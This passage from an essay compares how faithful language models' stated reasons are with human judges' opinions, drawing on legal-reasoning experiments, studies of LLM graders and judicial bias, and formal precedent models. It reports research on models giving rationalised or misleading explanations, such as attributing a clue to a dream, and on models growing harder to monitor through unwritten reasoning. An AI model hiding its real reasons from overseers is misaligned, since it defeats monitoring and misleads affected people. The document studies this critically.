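Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a real version of this experiment. They tested seven models with publicly available weights, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used four collections of legal problems:

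- **ECHR:** The model reads the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and decides whether the state violated a particular article of the Convention.
- **SCOTUS:** The model reads the beginning of a US Supreme Court opinion and decides whether the case belongs to a particular area of law, such as criminal procedure.
- **ContractNLI:** The model reads a confidentiality agreement and decides whether it contains a particular obligation.
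- **CaseHOLD:** The model reads an excerpt from a US judgment that cites a precedent, and chooses the missing statement of the court's holding from five options.

For the first three, the researchers kept the text of the case and changed the article, area of law or obligation in the question. For example, they asked whether a state had violated Article 8 (private and family life), then asked about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) on the same facts. For CaseHOLD, they replaced only the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe". Most comparisons used thirty cases per model.

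The instructions told the models to name the authority they relied on, and they named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. The answers themselves changed much less consistently:

| Collection | What the researchers changed | Answers that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CaseHOLD | Name of the precedent | 0% to 21.7% |
| ECHR | Article of the Convention | 31.0% to 65.5% |
| SCOTUS | Area of law | 30.0% to 76.7% |
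| ContractNLI | Contractual obligation | 43.3% to 50.0% |

The contrast is less damning than it looks. Even a perfect model, which would always name the correct authority, would sometimes keep the same verdict, because a state may have violated both articles or neither. The CaseHOLD result is especially hard to interpret because the excerpt and the five options stayed the same, so a good lawyer could often choose the right holding without knowing the precedent's name.

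The researchers dealt with part of this problem by running the test again on cases where the correct answers differed. A perfect model would change its verdict in all of them. They also measured how often rewording the question changed the verdict, although only for five models and one pair of ECHR articles. The results for that pair, in percentages, were:

| Model | Article changed | Question reworded | Difference | Article changed, correct answers differ |
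| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 13.8 | 19.5 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 23.3 | 35.3 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 14.8 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 43.3 |

The article affected the verdicts, since for every model, changing it had a larger effect than rewording the question. But rewording alone changed between about one verdict in seven and one in four, which is alarming because a litigant would not expect to lose over how a clerk phrased the question.

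The last column is the best evidence that the verdicts depended too little on the article. The equivalent figures were 33.3% to 66.7% for SCOTUS and 50.0% to 66.7% for ContractNLI, which had at most 12 usable cases per model.

Some of the shortfall from 100% may come from ordinary legal mistakes. Suppose a model fully takes the article into account but answers only 80% of questions correctly, and its mistakes on the two questions are unrelated. When the correct answers differ, its verdict changes if it gets both questions right or both wrong, which happens 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Applying this formula to each model's accuracy in the main ECHR sample gives expected rates from about 50% to 80% for the five models. Each model's actual rate was lower than its expected rate, and the actual rates ranged from 21% to 53%. This rough comparison suggests that random errors don't explain the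 whole shortfall.

Sadhu and colleagues also asked about a placeholder authority with no legal standing. This changed 43.3% of ECHR verdicts for Qwen3-8B and 51.7% for Qwen3-14B, more than a real article did. They count this as an unresolved problem for their method, but the right answer to a question about a non-existent article is presumably "no violation". Half of the cases in the main sample involved a real violation of the original article, so a perfect model would change its verdict about 50% of the time.

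The researchers also used activations to estimate, at the end of each sentence, which verdict the model was leaning towards. After the verdict had settled, the models named the article again in only 20% to 70% of the main ECHR cases. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that models name the authority as a formality and then decide mainly on the facts. This is plausible, but a model can use an article without naming it again.

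The samples were small. Qwen3-8B's figure of 33.3%, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from 14.8% to 51.9%, and most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The study included no frontier models (the most capable available), so the exact rates are weak evidence about how those models would perform. One model trained specifically in legal reasoning did no better than the general models as a group, but the researchers had to reconstruct it from incomplete public files.

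The experiment also changed the question, not the model's argument. A changed verdict shows that the model's answer depended on which article it had to consider, but the model could still have reached the new verdict for reasons it didn't state. So the study gives good reason not to trust a citation on its own, but it can't show how often the rest of the legal argument was a rationalisation.

### Model judges and moral arguments

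Developers often use language models to grade the answers of other models, as in Constitutional AI. These graders can also explain their verdicts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether irrelevant labels affect those verdicts. In most of their experiments, five small models compared two summaries of the same document. Another model had written both summaries, which differed only in wording. The researchers labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software.

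The graders first saw false labels and then the true ones. When they gave a direct verdict with a short explanation, they changed the verdict after the correction in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries stayed the same.

Asking for more reasoning did not fix this. Graders that worked through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding still changed their verdicts in 76% to 82% of cases. In a separate test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The irrelevant difference in length was then reflected in 48% to 70% of explanations from graders that reasoned first, compared with 30% to 55% from graders that gave direct verdicts.

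A stricter procedure worked better. The grader first wrote notes that quoted the relevant passages but gave no verdict. It could not edit these notes afterwards and had to score the summaries from them alone. Graders using this procedure changed their verdicts after the correction in only 5% to 22% of cases. They also declared more ties, but this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the graders that worked through the four criteria declared many ties too.

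Tapwal and colleagues report that the explanations changed substantially with the labels even when the verdict stayed the same. Their figures are hard to believe because they range from 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical, and by the paper's formula two unrelated explanations would score only about 0.5. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, so the procedure of writing notes first is promising but needs more testing.

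In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife, and collected more than 600 responses. Another model sorted the explanations using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. The highest two stages, which appeal to abstract principles such as human rights, accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with a typical figure of about 20% for people.

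The models wrote in this lofty style whatever the dilemma. Most chose actions that broadly matched their explanations, but some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded explanations for choices that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages. This mismatch is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons rather than their choices, and someone at any stage could decide to steal the drug. Kasat and colleagues also never changed a reason to see whether the choice would change with it. Their results do show that the quality of a model's moral language is a poor guide to how it decided, since nearly all the models use lofty language nearly all the time.

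### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Many researchers think these results make chain of thought look less informative than it is. The evaluation organisation METR makes this case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argues that a chain of thought is a scratchpad that helps a model with hard problems, so the text should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it. Most hint experiments use hints so simple that a model has little need to write about them.

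METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a line of Latin-looking text and adding 4,002.

The researchers examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the clue. They found only three in which it plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. They also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Detection was nearly as good for the easy clues, even though the models often didn't mention using them.

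This is strong evidence that chain of thought can help people catch a model doing something it shouldn't. One weakness is that METR wrote an unusual prompt to push the models to use the clues, because they usually ignored them, and this prompt may also have made the models more likely to disclose that they had used them.

The bigger issue for judicial reasons is what METR counted as faithful. A model passed if it wrote out the main steps, even if it lied about where they came from. In one of METR's illustrations, a model claims to have seen part of the calculation in a dream. That explanation would be enough for a monitor who only wants to know whether the model used the clue, but not for a litigant, who needs to know whether the judge took the decisive point from the evidence or from somewhere else. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even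 on complex clues.

It is also unclear how many legal decisions require a model to write out its reasoning. It may need to do so to calculate damages from a long series of payments. But it can often produce a plausible "violation" or "no violation" immediately, and the argument that follows may not affect the verdict. A tester can check this by asking for the verdict alone. If the model does just as well, METR's result offers little reassurance about the reasons the model writes when asked.

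Models can do a rapidly growing range of tasks without writing out their working. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test in which models solved maths problems without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

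Barez and colleagues consider whether faithfulness is too strict a standard, since people, including judges, also rationalise. They reply that developers may accidentally train a model to hide its real reasons, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations in a way they could never inspect a person's thoughts. They accept that an unfaithful explanation can be useful, for instance by giving a doctor a sound argument to check. But of the 1,000 papers on chain of thought they surveyed, 217 relied on the chain of thought as a true account of how the model worked. Anyone who relies on a legal AI system's explanations in this way should test the system on the kind of case it will decide, and again whenever the developer replaces the model.

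## Applying the same test to human judges

A judge's opinion can be unfaithful in the same ways as a model's explanation. Researchers can't inspect a judge's thinking the way they can inspect a model's activations, but they can change one feature of a case, give the versions to different judges, and compare the judges' decisions with their written reasons.

### The decision first, the opinion afterwards

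The suspicion that opinions are rationalisations is much older than language models. In the 1920s and 1930s, a group of American lawyers called the legal realists argued that opinions hide how judges really decide. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that in difficult cases he studied the material, brooded over it and waited for a "hunch" about the right result. Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges usually start from a conclusion and then look for premises to support it. According to Spellman and Schauer's *Legal Reasoning* (2012), the realists also thought that judges were prone to the same reasoning problems as ordinary people.

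An opinion written after a hunch may still give the judge's real reasons. An experienced judge may react to the same facts that the opinion later cites, much as a doctor may suspect pneumonia before listing the symptoms. The test is whether the judge would have decided differently if those facts had been different. Comparing published opinions can't settle this, because real cases differ from one another in dozens of ways at once.

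### One appeal and two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran the experiment on 31 US federal judges. Each had a little under an hour to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied army in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The legal question was whether aiding and abetting requires "specific direction", meaning help aimed at the crimes and not just at the army's war effort. Both sides agreed that the general must go free if specific direction is required.

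The researchers randomly assigned each judge a precedent and a defendant. Some judges received *Šainović*, which supported a conviction because the tribunal had rejected the specific direction requirement after a long discussion. Others received *Vasiljević*, which gave some support for an acquittal because it mentioned specific direction while explaining a different kind of liability. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later worked for reconciliation, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who told the court he was only sorry that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Neither man's attitude had any bearing on the legal question.

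The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but the defendant had a large one. The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

According to Spamann and Klöhn, the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and other legal and policy points but did not mention the defendants' characteristics. The full reasons, printed in their *Online Appendix*, contain one small exception. A judge who upheld Horvat's conviction faulted him for not condemning the crimes at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

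The reasons also show how much discretion the law left the judges. Of the nine judges who discussed *Vasiljević*, seven declined to follow it, several because they considered its remark about specific direction obiter. All five judges who discussed *Šainović* in Vuković's case followed it, but three of the six who discussed it in Horvat's case did not. One of those three distinguished it because the earlier defendant had commanded the troops and been at the scene. A judge in Vuković's case conceded that the tribunal's statement was obiter but proposed to make it binding law anyway. These are ordinary legal arguments, and nobody reading just one of these opinions would suspect that the general's attitude had mattered.

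### How far the finding goes

The lack of a precedent effect is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks. Both precedents left room for argument, so the judges were free not to follow them. A judge who calls *Vasiljević* obiter is in effect predicting that a different remark in it would not have changed the decision, and the experiment supports that prediction.

The gap between the defendants is harder to explain away. Someone could argue that remorse is evidence of what the general had intended, but no judge made that argument. The cause of the gap is less clear, because Horvat and Vuković differed in nationality and in their later careers as well as in remorse. "Sympathy" is a convenient name for the judges' reactions to all these differences, and those reactions might include prejudice against Serbs.

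A gap of 45 points is probably much too large as a general estimate. In *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including 29 from the United States. The gap between the defendants was nine points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). For most countries, they added a much stronger precedent for acquittal, a disguised version of the tribunal's decision in the real case. Judges who received it upheld the conviction only six points less often than judges whose precedent supported conviction.

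That study also compared what judges cited with what affected their decisions. The precedent's estimated effect was about twice as large, at 10 to 11 points, among judges who mentioned it in their reasons, but this too could have been chance. So a citation may be weak evidence of influence.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no sympathy effect and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. Katz (2025) did find sympathy bias in studies of 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, but the bias was weaker when participants had to follow the plain meaning of the legal text.

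Chinese judges show the opposite mismatch between influences and stated reasons. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that precedent did seem to influence their decisions, although they rarely mentioned it. They are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most have said in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role. Judges evidently write the kinds of reasons that their legal system accepts. They also have many such reasons to choose from, since Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that Chinese judges may use a range of legal techniques to justify a biased result.

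These findings do not mean that judges ignore the law whenever they dislike it. Spamann and colleagues point out that American courts have followed the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, including courts that had previously ruled the other way. Their own results concern cases that precedent does not clearly settle, which are also the cases in which a losing party would most want to know the real reason for the decision.

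### The same appeal before GPT-4o

In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It received the briefs and agreed facts word for word, but only summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, which were too long for it. They ran each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times and compared the results with those of the federal judges and of 91 law students from Spamann and Klöhn's *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024).

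The differences that Posner and Saran report between the groups imply roughly these rates:

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges upheld conviction | Students upheld conviction | GPT-4o upheld conviction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Acquittal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Acquittal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

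In these data, the judges' gap between the defendants is about 37 points instead of 45, partly because three decisions that contradicted the judges' own reasons were corrected. Each percentage for the judges is based on ten people or fewer.

GPT-4o and the judges disagreed most in the top row, where the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic general. They were 1.77 apart on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions on which 0.8 counts as large. Averaged over both defendants, GPT-4o's rate fell from 98% to 76% and the students' from 92% to 60% when the precedent changed from supporting conviction to supporting acquittal. The judges' rate rose from about 65% to 86%, the opposite of what the precedents supported, though this could easily be chance. Changing the defendant made no significant difference to GPT-4o's or the students' rates.

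Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly. This seems generous, because the model upheld about three quarters of the convictions even when the precedent supported acquittal. They suggest that it may be biased towards upholding decisions, since appeal courts usually uphold them.

The written reasons differed too:

| Reasons that mention | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
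| Precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| The statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |

GPT-4o wrote the most legalistic explanations, and none of the three groups cited sympathy as an influence. GPT-4o's decisions never contradicted its stated reasons, while about 10% of the judges' decisions contradicted theirs, though the judges were working under time pressure.

GPT-4o's explanations also fail the test. It cited precedent in nearly every answer, yet changing the precedent changed its rate of upholding convictions by only 22 points. When Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, the precedent no longer had a significant effect, but 89% of its explanations still referred to precedent. GPT-4o had always upheld the conviction in the version with the sympathetic general and the precedent supporting conviction. When they told it to decide that version as a legal realist,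 it still upheld the conviction every time and added policy arguments for the same result. They also asked for decisions without explanations and got much the same results, which suggests that writing the explanation had little effect on the decision.

Posner and Saran then asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. This time the defendant had a significant effect, which the explanations again did not mention. They say this brought the model closer to the human judges, but they also report that it agreed more often with the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, which is the reverse of what the judges did.

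To check the result, the researchers ran the experiment 14 more times, using seven models at two settings each. In 12 of these runs, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', but they could still be far from the students'. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, differed from the students by 33 points on average. GPT-4.1 was closer to the judges, and at one setting precedent shifted its decisions in the wrong direction.

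Some of the newer models did respond to the defendant. Llama 4 Scout was harsher on the unsympathetic general at both settings, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic one at one setting. The cues about the defendant appeared only in the briefs and the agreed facts, which GPT-4o received in full. This rules out Posner and Saran's suggestion that GPT-4o may have missed subtle cues because it read summaries.

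Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used the car accident case. The language model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

Posner and Saran think GPT-4o is probably a worse judge than the professionals, because otherwise students would be better judges too. I don't find this convincing, because students could handle one question about precedent better than judges and still be worse at assessing witnesses or running a trial. Posner and Saran also argue that judges are right to depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. That may be so, but I find it hard to see what bad outcome the judges avoided by treating a polite general more leniently than a rude one.

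### Does having to write reasons change the decision?

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) points out that reasons can be part of making a decision as well as something a court publishes afterwards. Judges sometimes report that an opinion "won't write", meaning they changed their minds because they could not produce a good argument for their original decision. If this happens often, the duty to give reasons improves decisions even when the published reasons are incomplete.

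Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this on Chinese judges. They decided whether a defendant had acted in self-defence or committed manslaughter, and some read a version of the case with an irrelevant suggestion that he was a corrupt official. Among judges who decided immediately, those who read this version were harsher. It had significantly less effect on judges who had to write their reasons first.

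Making judges wait before they decided had a similar effect, so the benefit may come from stopping to think rather than from writing. Liu also found that having someone else write the reasons, as law clerks often do, reinforced the bias. That result should worry judges who use AI to draft their opinions.

Spamann and Klöhn's judges gave their reasons after reaching a verdict, so the experiment does not show whether writing the reasons first would have changed the outcome. The order may matter, because in ordinary practice a judge can still change the result while drafting.

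In *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) ran four preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. The experiments used "hard cases", in which applying the legal rule would seem unfair. The researchers tested whether having to give reasons makes people less willing to depart from the rule, and whether giving reasons changes how much one decision influences the next.

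Katz and Zamir then compared people with language models in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports about 50,000 decisions by laypeople, legal professionals including judges, and three models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Requiring reasons had little effect on the models' decisions, unlike the humans'. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored fairness, and when told to do justice, they disregarded the legal rules. People tended to balance law and justice.

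This suggests that asking for reasons can discipline a judge, though it did not discipline these models. The contrast may not hold for newer models that reason at length before they answer, especially on problems they can't solve without writing out the steps.

Katz and Zamir note that courts, too, issue many decisions without detailed reasons, or without any. Juries in England and the United States normally announce only a verdict. If a legal system accepts all these decisions as legitimate, it can't also hold that every legitimate decision needs a faithful written explanation.

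### Reaching a decision and justifying it

The standard defence of judicial opinions is that they are meant to justify decisions, not to record how judges reached them. Wellman (1985), in *Practical Reasoning and Judicial Justification*, separates the argument a judge gives for a decision from the psychological steps that led to it. He argues that lawyers assess an opinion by asking whether its argument is valid. Similarly, mathematicians judge a theorem by its proof, even if it began as a guess.

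Wellman considers the objection that there are no shared standards for judging legal arguments, since lawyers so often disagree about them. He replies that lawyers also argue with each other about who is right, which would be pointless without common standards. He compares a theory of legal justification to a grammar. Lawyers can recognise a bad argument without being able to state the rule it breaks, much as speakers can with a bad sentence.

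This defence works well for a single opinion. Much as an appeal court does, we can ask whether the judge who distinguished *Šainović* was right that commanding the troops makes a difference, and we don't need to know how the judge felt about Horvat.

The defence works less well for a series of decisions. If the law allows a respectable argument for either result, each opinion may be sound even though judges use one argument for likeable defendants and the other for unlikeable ones. Vuković could not show anything wrong with the opinion in his own case. His complaint would be that Horvat benefited from an argument that was not applied to him, and only a comparison across many cases could reveal this. So the defence answers the question of whether a reason justifies the result, but it still matters whether the judge decided the case for that reason.

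### Should machines have to meet a stricter standard?

If a judge's opinion can be unfaithful and still count, it may seem unfair to reject a model's explanations for the same fault. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues made a related argument in 2019. They argued that human decisions are often opaque too, that we normally accept a person's reasons as an explanation without asking what happened in the brain, and that people who demand much more from algorithms may be applying a double standard. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes justified, and applied their argument to automated transport.

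Posner and Saran also seem to favour a double standard. They argue that an AI that perfectly imitated human judges would decide partly on non-legal grounds while writing purely legal explanations, and they find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting this. Yet the human judges in the experiment did the same, by Posner and Saran's own account.

I think Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody should reject a model merely because its explanations fall short of an ideal that judges also fail to meet. But judges and models still differ in several ways that support asking more of the models.

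The most practical difference is that we can test a model much more thoroughly than a judge. Spamann and Klöhn could give each judge only one version of the appeal, because a judge who had seen both would have noticed the change. They could therefore show that the defendant affected the group's decisions, but not which judges would have decided differently. A developer can run the same model on both versions hundreds of times before the model decides a real case. We should therefore expect developers to collect this evidence, though it would be unreasonable to demand it from a judge.

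People also have long experience of human bias. Lawyers know that a judge may treat a remorseful defendant more leniently, so they can watch for this and argue against it. They would be less likely to expect a model to be harsher on the remorseful defendant, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was at one setting, or to change its verdict because someone reworded the question, as the models in Sadhu and colleagues' experiment often did.

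Finally, judges differ from one another far more than runs of the same model do. Katz and Zamir found much less variation in the models' decisions than in people's. Consistency is usually a virtue in a court, since the outcome should not depend on which judge hears the case. But variation among judges also limits the damage that any one judge's prejudice can do, and it makes appeals more useful, because the next judge may not share the prejudice. If a legal system used one model for thousands of cases, the same hidden influence could affect all of them, and an appeal to another copy of that model would probably not correct it.

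## Working out what a stated reason commits later decisions to

A reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer based an argument on this in his 1995 article "Giving Reasons" and restated it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one on other days when rain is forecast. A doctor who prescribes a statin because a patient has high cholesterol has a reason to prescribe it to other patients with high cholesterol, although other considerations may outweigh that reason.

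The same is true of courts. In *Knight v Kaiser Co.*, a plaintiff whose son had suffocated under a sand pile argued that the pile was an "attractive nuisance", meaning a hazard likely to tempt children. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument by explaining why sand piles in general are not attractive nuisances. The case concerned only one sand pile, but owners of others could now expect the same reasoning to apply to them.

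Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. Other people rely on the reason, so the court takes on a presumptive commitment to decide later cases the same way when the reason applies. Similarly, if someone gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children, a friend is entitled to ask them to support a similar charity. The donor can still refuse by pointing to a difference between the two charities, or because they have run out of money.

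Courts sometimes break these commitments. In *Shelley v Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce racially restrictive property agreements, reasoning that private discrimination becomes the state's own action when its courts enforce it. That reason would also cover a racist will, or the prosecution of a trespasser whom the owner had excluded because of race. The Court never applied it that broadly. According to Schauer, when lawyers call a decision "unprincipled", they typically mean that the court gave a reason it was unwilling to follow later.

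A stated reason commits the court even if it did not actually move the judge, and Schauer thinks that many opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid. This offers some help to Vuković, the unsympathetic general in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment. One judge refused to apply a precedent to Horvat because the earlier defendant had commanded the troops and been at the scene. If later courts held that judge to this reason, Vuković could rely on it too, since he had done exactly what Horvat did, even if the judge had simply liked Horvat.

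To get this benefit, somebody has to work out which later cases a reason covers.

### Recording a precedent with and without its reason

Researchers in AI and law have a standard way to do this, which goes back to programs called HYPO and CATO. They describe each case as a set of factors, which are recurring types of fact that favour one side. Their usual example is a dispute in which a company accuses a rival of misusing a trade secret. The first three factors on each side of this table are standard ones, and the rest are invented to make up the numbers:

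| | Favours the plaintiff | | Favours the defendant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p1 | The defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff | d1 | The information is available elsewhere |
| p2 | The defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees | d2 | People can work out the secret by taking the product apart |
| p3 | The plaintiff took security measures | d3 | The plaintiff had voluntarily told outsiders |
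| p4 | The defendant had signed a confidentiality agreement | d4 | The defendant did some of the research itself |
| p5 | The defendant's product is an exact copy | d5 | The plaintiff waited years before suing |

Each factor is either present or absent, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible fact situations.

The philosopher John Horty developed two models of how past cases constrain new ones. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines both compactly. A precedent has three parts: the factors that were present, the outcome, and a reason, which is a set of those factors that favour the winner. The precedent establishes that its reason takes priority over all the opposing factors in the case combined.

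In symbols, let X be the reason and let L be the set of the loser's factors that were present. If A is a set of factors favouring the winner and B is a set favouring the loser, then:

the precedent ranks A above B whenever X ⊆ A and B ⊆ L

So anything at least as strong as the reason outranks anything no stronger than the opposing considerations it outweighed. A collection of precedents is consistent if it never ranks both A above B and B above A. A court respects precedent if adding its decision leaves the collection consistent.

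The models differ only in what X contains. In the result model, X contains every factor that favoured the winner, because nothing shows which of them mattered. In the reason model, X contains only the factors the court gave as its reason.

Suppose a court decides for the plaintiff in a case with plaintiff factors p1, p2 and p3 and defendant factors d1 and d2. If the court records only the outcome, a later court must decide for the plaintiff when the new case has all of p1, p2 and p3, and no defendant factors other than d1 and d2. The precedent therefore settles 16 situations, because p4, p5, d1 and d2 can each be present or absent.

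Now suppose the opinion explains that the plaintiff wins because the defendant obtained the secret by deception. The reason is p1 alone, so a new case no longer needs p2 or p3. Four plaintiff factors are now free to vary, which gives 16 combinations:

| What goes on record | Ranking | Situations settled for the plaintiff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The outcome only | p1, p2 and p3 together above d1 and d2 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
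| The outcome, with p1 and p2 as the reason | p1 and p2 together above d1 and d2 | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| The outcome, with p1 as the reason | p1 above d1 and d2 | 16 × 4 = 64 |

Each factor the court leaves out of its reason doubles the number of situations the precedent settles. Each opposing factor the reason outweighs also doubles that number, so a plaintiff who wins a difficult case sets a more useful precedent than one who wins an easy case. But even with the reason on record, this precedent leaves 960 of the 1,024 situations open.

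Two courts can agree about this case and still commit themselves to different decisions in later ones. A court that relied on the bribery (p2) would also settle 64 situations, but only 32 of them would be the same. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports this kind of difference between people and language models that reached the same moral verdicts and also chose a category for their reasons. For one group of scenarios, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while frontier models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). An auditor who compared only the verdicts would not notice this difference until a case came up in which the two reasons led to different verdicts.

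### Contradicting a precedent and distinguishing it

Suppose the next case contains only p1 (the defendant deceived the plaintiff) and d1 (the information was available elsewhere). The court decides for the defendant and gives d1 as its reason, which ranks d1 above p1.

If only the outcome of the first case is on record, the court may do this. The first court found that deception, bribery and security measures together outweighed d1 and d2, which doesn't show that deception alone would have. If the first court's reason is also on record, the new decision is inconsistent with it, because the first court ranked p1 above d1 and d2 together, and therefore above d1 alone, while the second court has ranked d1 above p1.

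The definitions imply that two decisions with opposite outcomes conflict exactly when the reason for each was also present in the other case. Here p1 was present in the second case and d1 in the first, so the two decisions conflict.

Suppose the plaintiff in the second case had also told outsiders the secret (d3). The court can then distinguish the first case and decide for the defendant, because the first court never had to weigh d3. But its reason has to include d3, because relying on d1 alone would contradict the first court just as before.

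If the court gives d3 as its reason, it ranks d3 above p1. All 64 original situations remain settled because none contains d3, and the new decision settles another 32 for the defendant. This suggests how a trial judge can distinguish a House of Lords decision without having the power to overrule it. The judge adds a ranking without changing the old one, although the rule "the plaintiff wins if there was deception" now has an exception.

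The formal test doesn't show whether the distinction is a good one. A court that disliked the first decision could rely on any new defendant factor, including the plaintiff's delay in suing (d5), and the collection would remain consistent. Somebody still has to judge whether the delay is a real reason to excuse deception.

### The same precedents as a classifier

Liu and colleagues connect these models with classifiers trained on past cases. They prove that a collection of precedents is consistent exactly when some classifier fits all of them and meets two conditions. The classifier must cover every possible fact situation. If it decides a case for one side, it must also decide for that side every case that has all of the first case's factors in that side's favour and no new factors against it.

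Their classifier can output "plaintiff", "defendant" or "?", which means either decision would be consistent. To include the court's reason, they reduce each precedent to that reason and the factors it overcame. In the example, the classifier must output "plaintiff" for a case with only p1, d1 and d2, even though no such case has come to court. The second condition then settles the other 63 situations.

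The most cautious classifier that fits this one precedent outputs "plaintiff" in 64 situations and "?" in the other 960. A network trained on outcome labels normally has no "?" output, so it gives an answer in all 1,024 situations. Nothing distinguishes the 64 in which the precedent entitles the plaintiff to win from the 960 in which the network is only predicting.

A network's probabilities don't show whether precedent settles a case. The network might give the plaintiff a 99% chance of winning a case that no precedent settles, because judges usually decide such cases that way. It might give only a 70% chance when precedent requires a ruling for the plaintiff, because its training data contained few similar cases.

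A developer can at least test whether the network gets the settled cases right. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, propose using logic of this kind to check a trained classifier's outputs against precedent. Their work is still theoretical, but in a small example like this one, the check needs only 64 runs.

### Holding a model to its own reasons

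The stored precedents do not have to come from a court. A developer can treat a language model's own decisions as precedents and check whether the model keeps to the reasons it gives:

1. Fix a list of factors, and note which ones are present in each case before the model decides it.
2. Have the model name the factors it considers sufficient for its decision.
3. Store the facts, the reason and the outcome.
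4. Compare each new decision with every stored decision that went the other way, and flag any pair in which the reason for each was present in the other case.
5. Send flagged decisions to a person, who can change the new outcome, ask whether some new factor justifies the difference, or retire the old reason.

Step 4 is cheap. With 10,000 stored decisions, a new one needs at most 10,000 comparisons between short lists.

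For example, the letting agency that uses a model to decide deposit disputes might get a claim from a landlord who has photographs of the damage, but made no inventory when the tenant moved in and waited months before claiming. The model decides for the tenant and gives the missing inventory as its reason. A month later, another landlord with photographs and no inventory claims promptly, and the model lets this landlord keep the deposit, giving the photographs as its reason. Each reason sounds sensible alone, but both cases had photographs and no inventory, so the program flags the pair. Without the stated reasons, it would find no conflict, because the first landlord's delay could explain the different outcomes.

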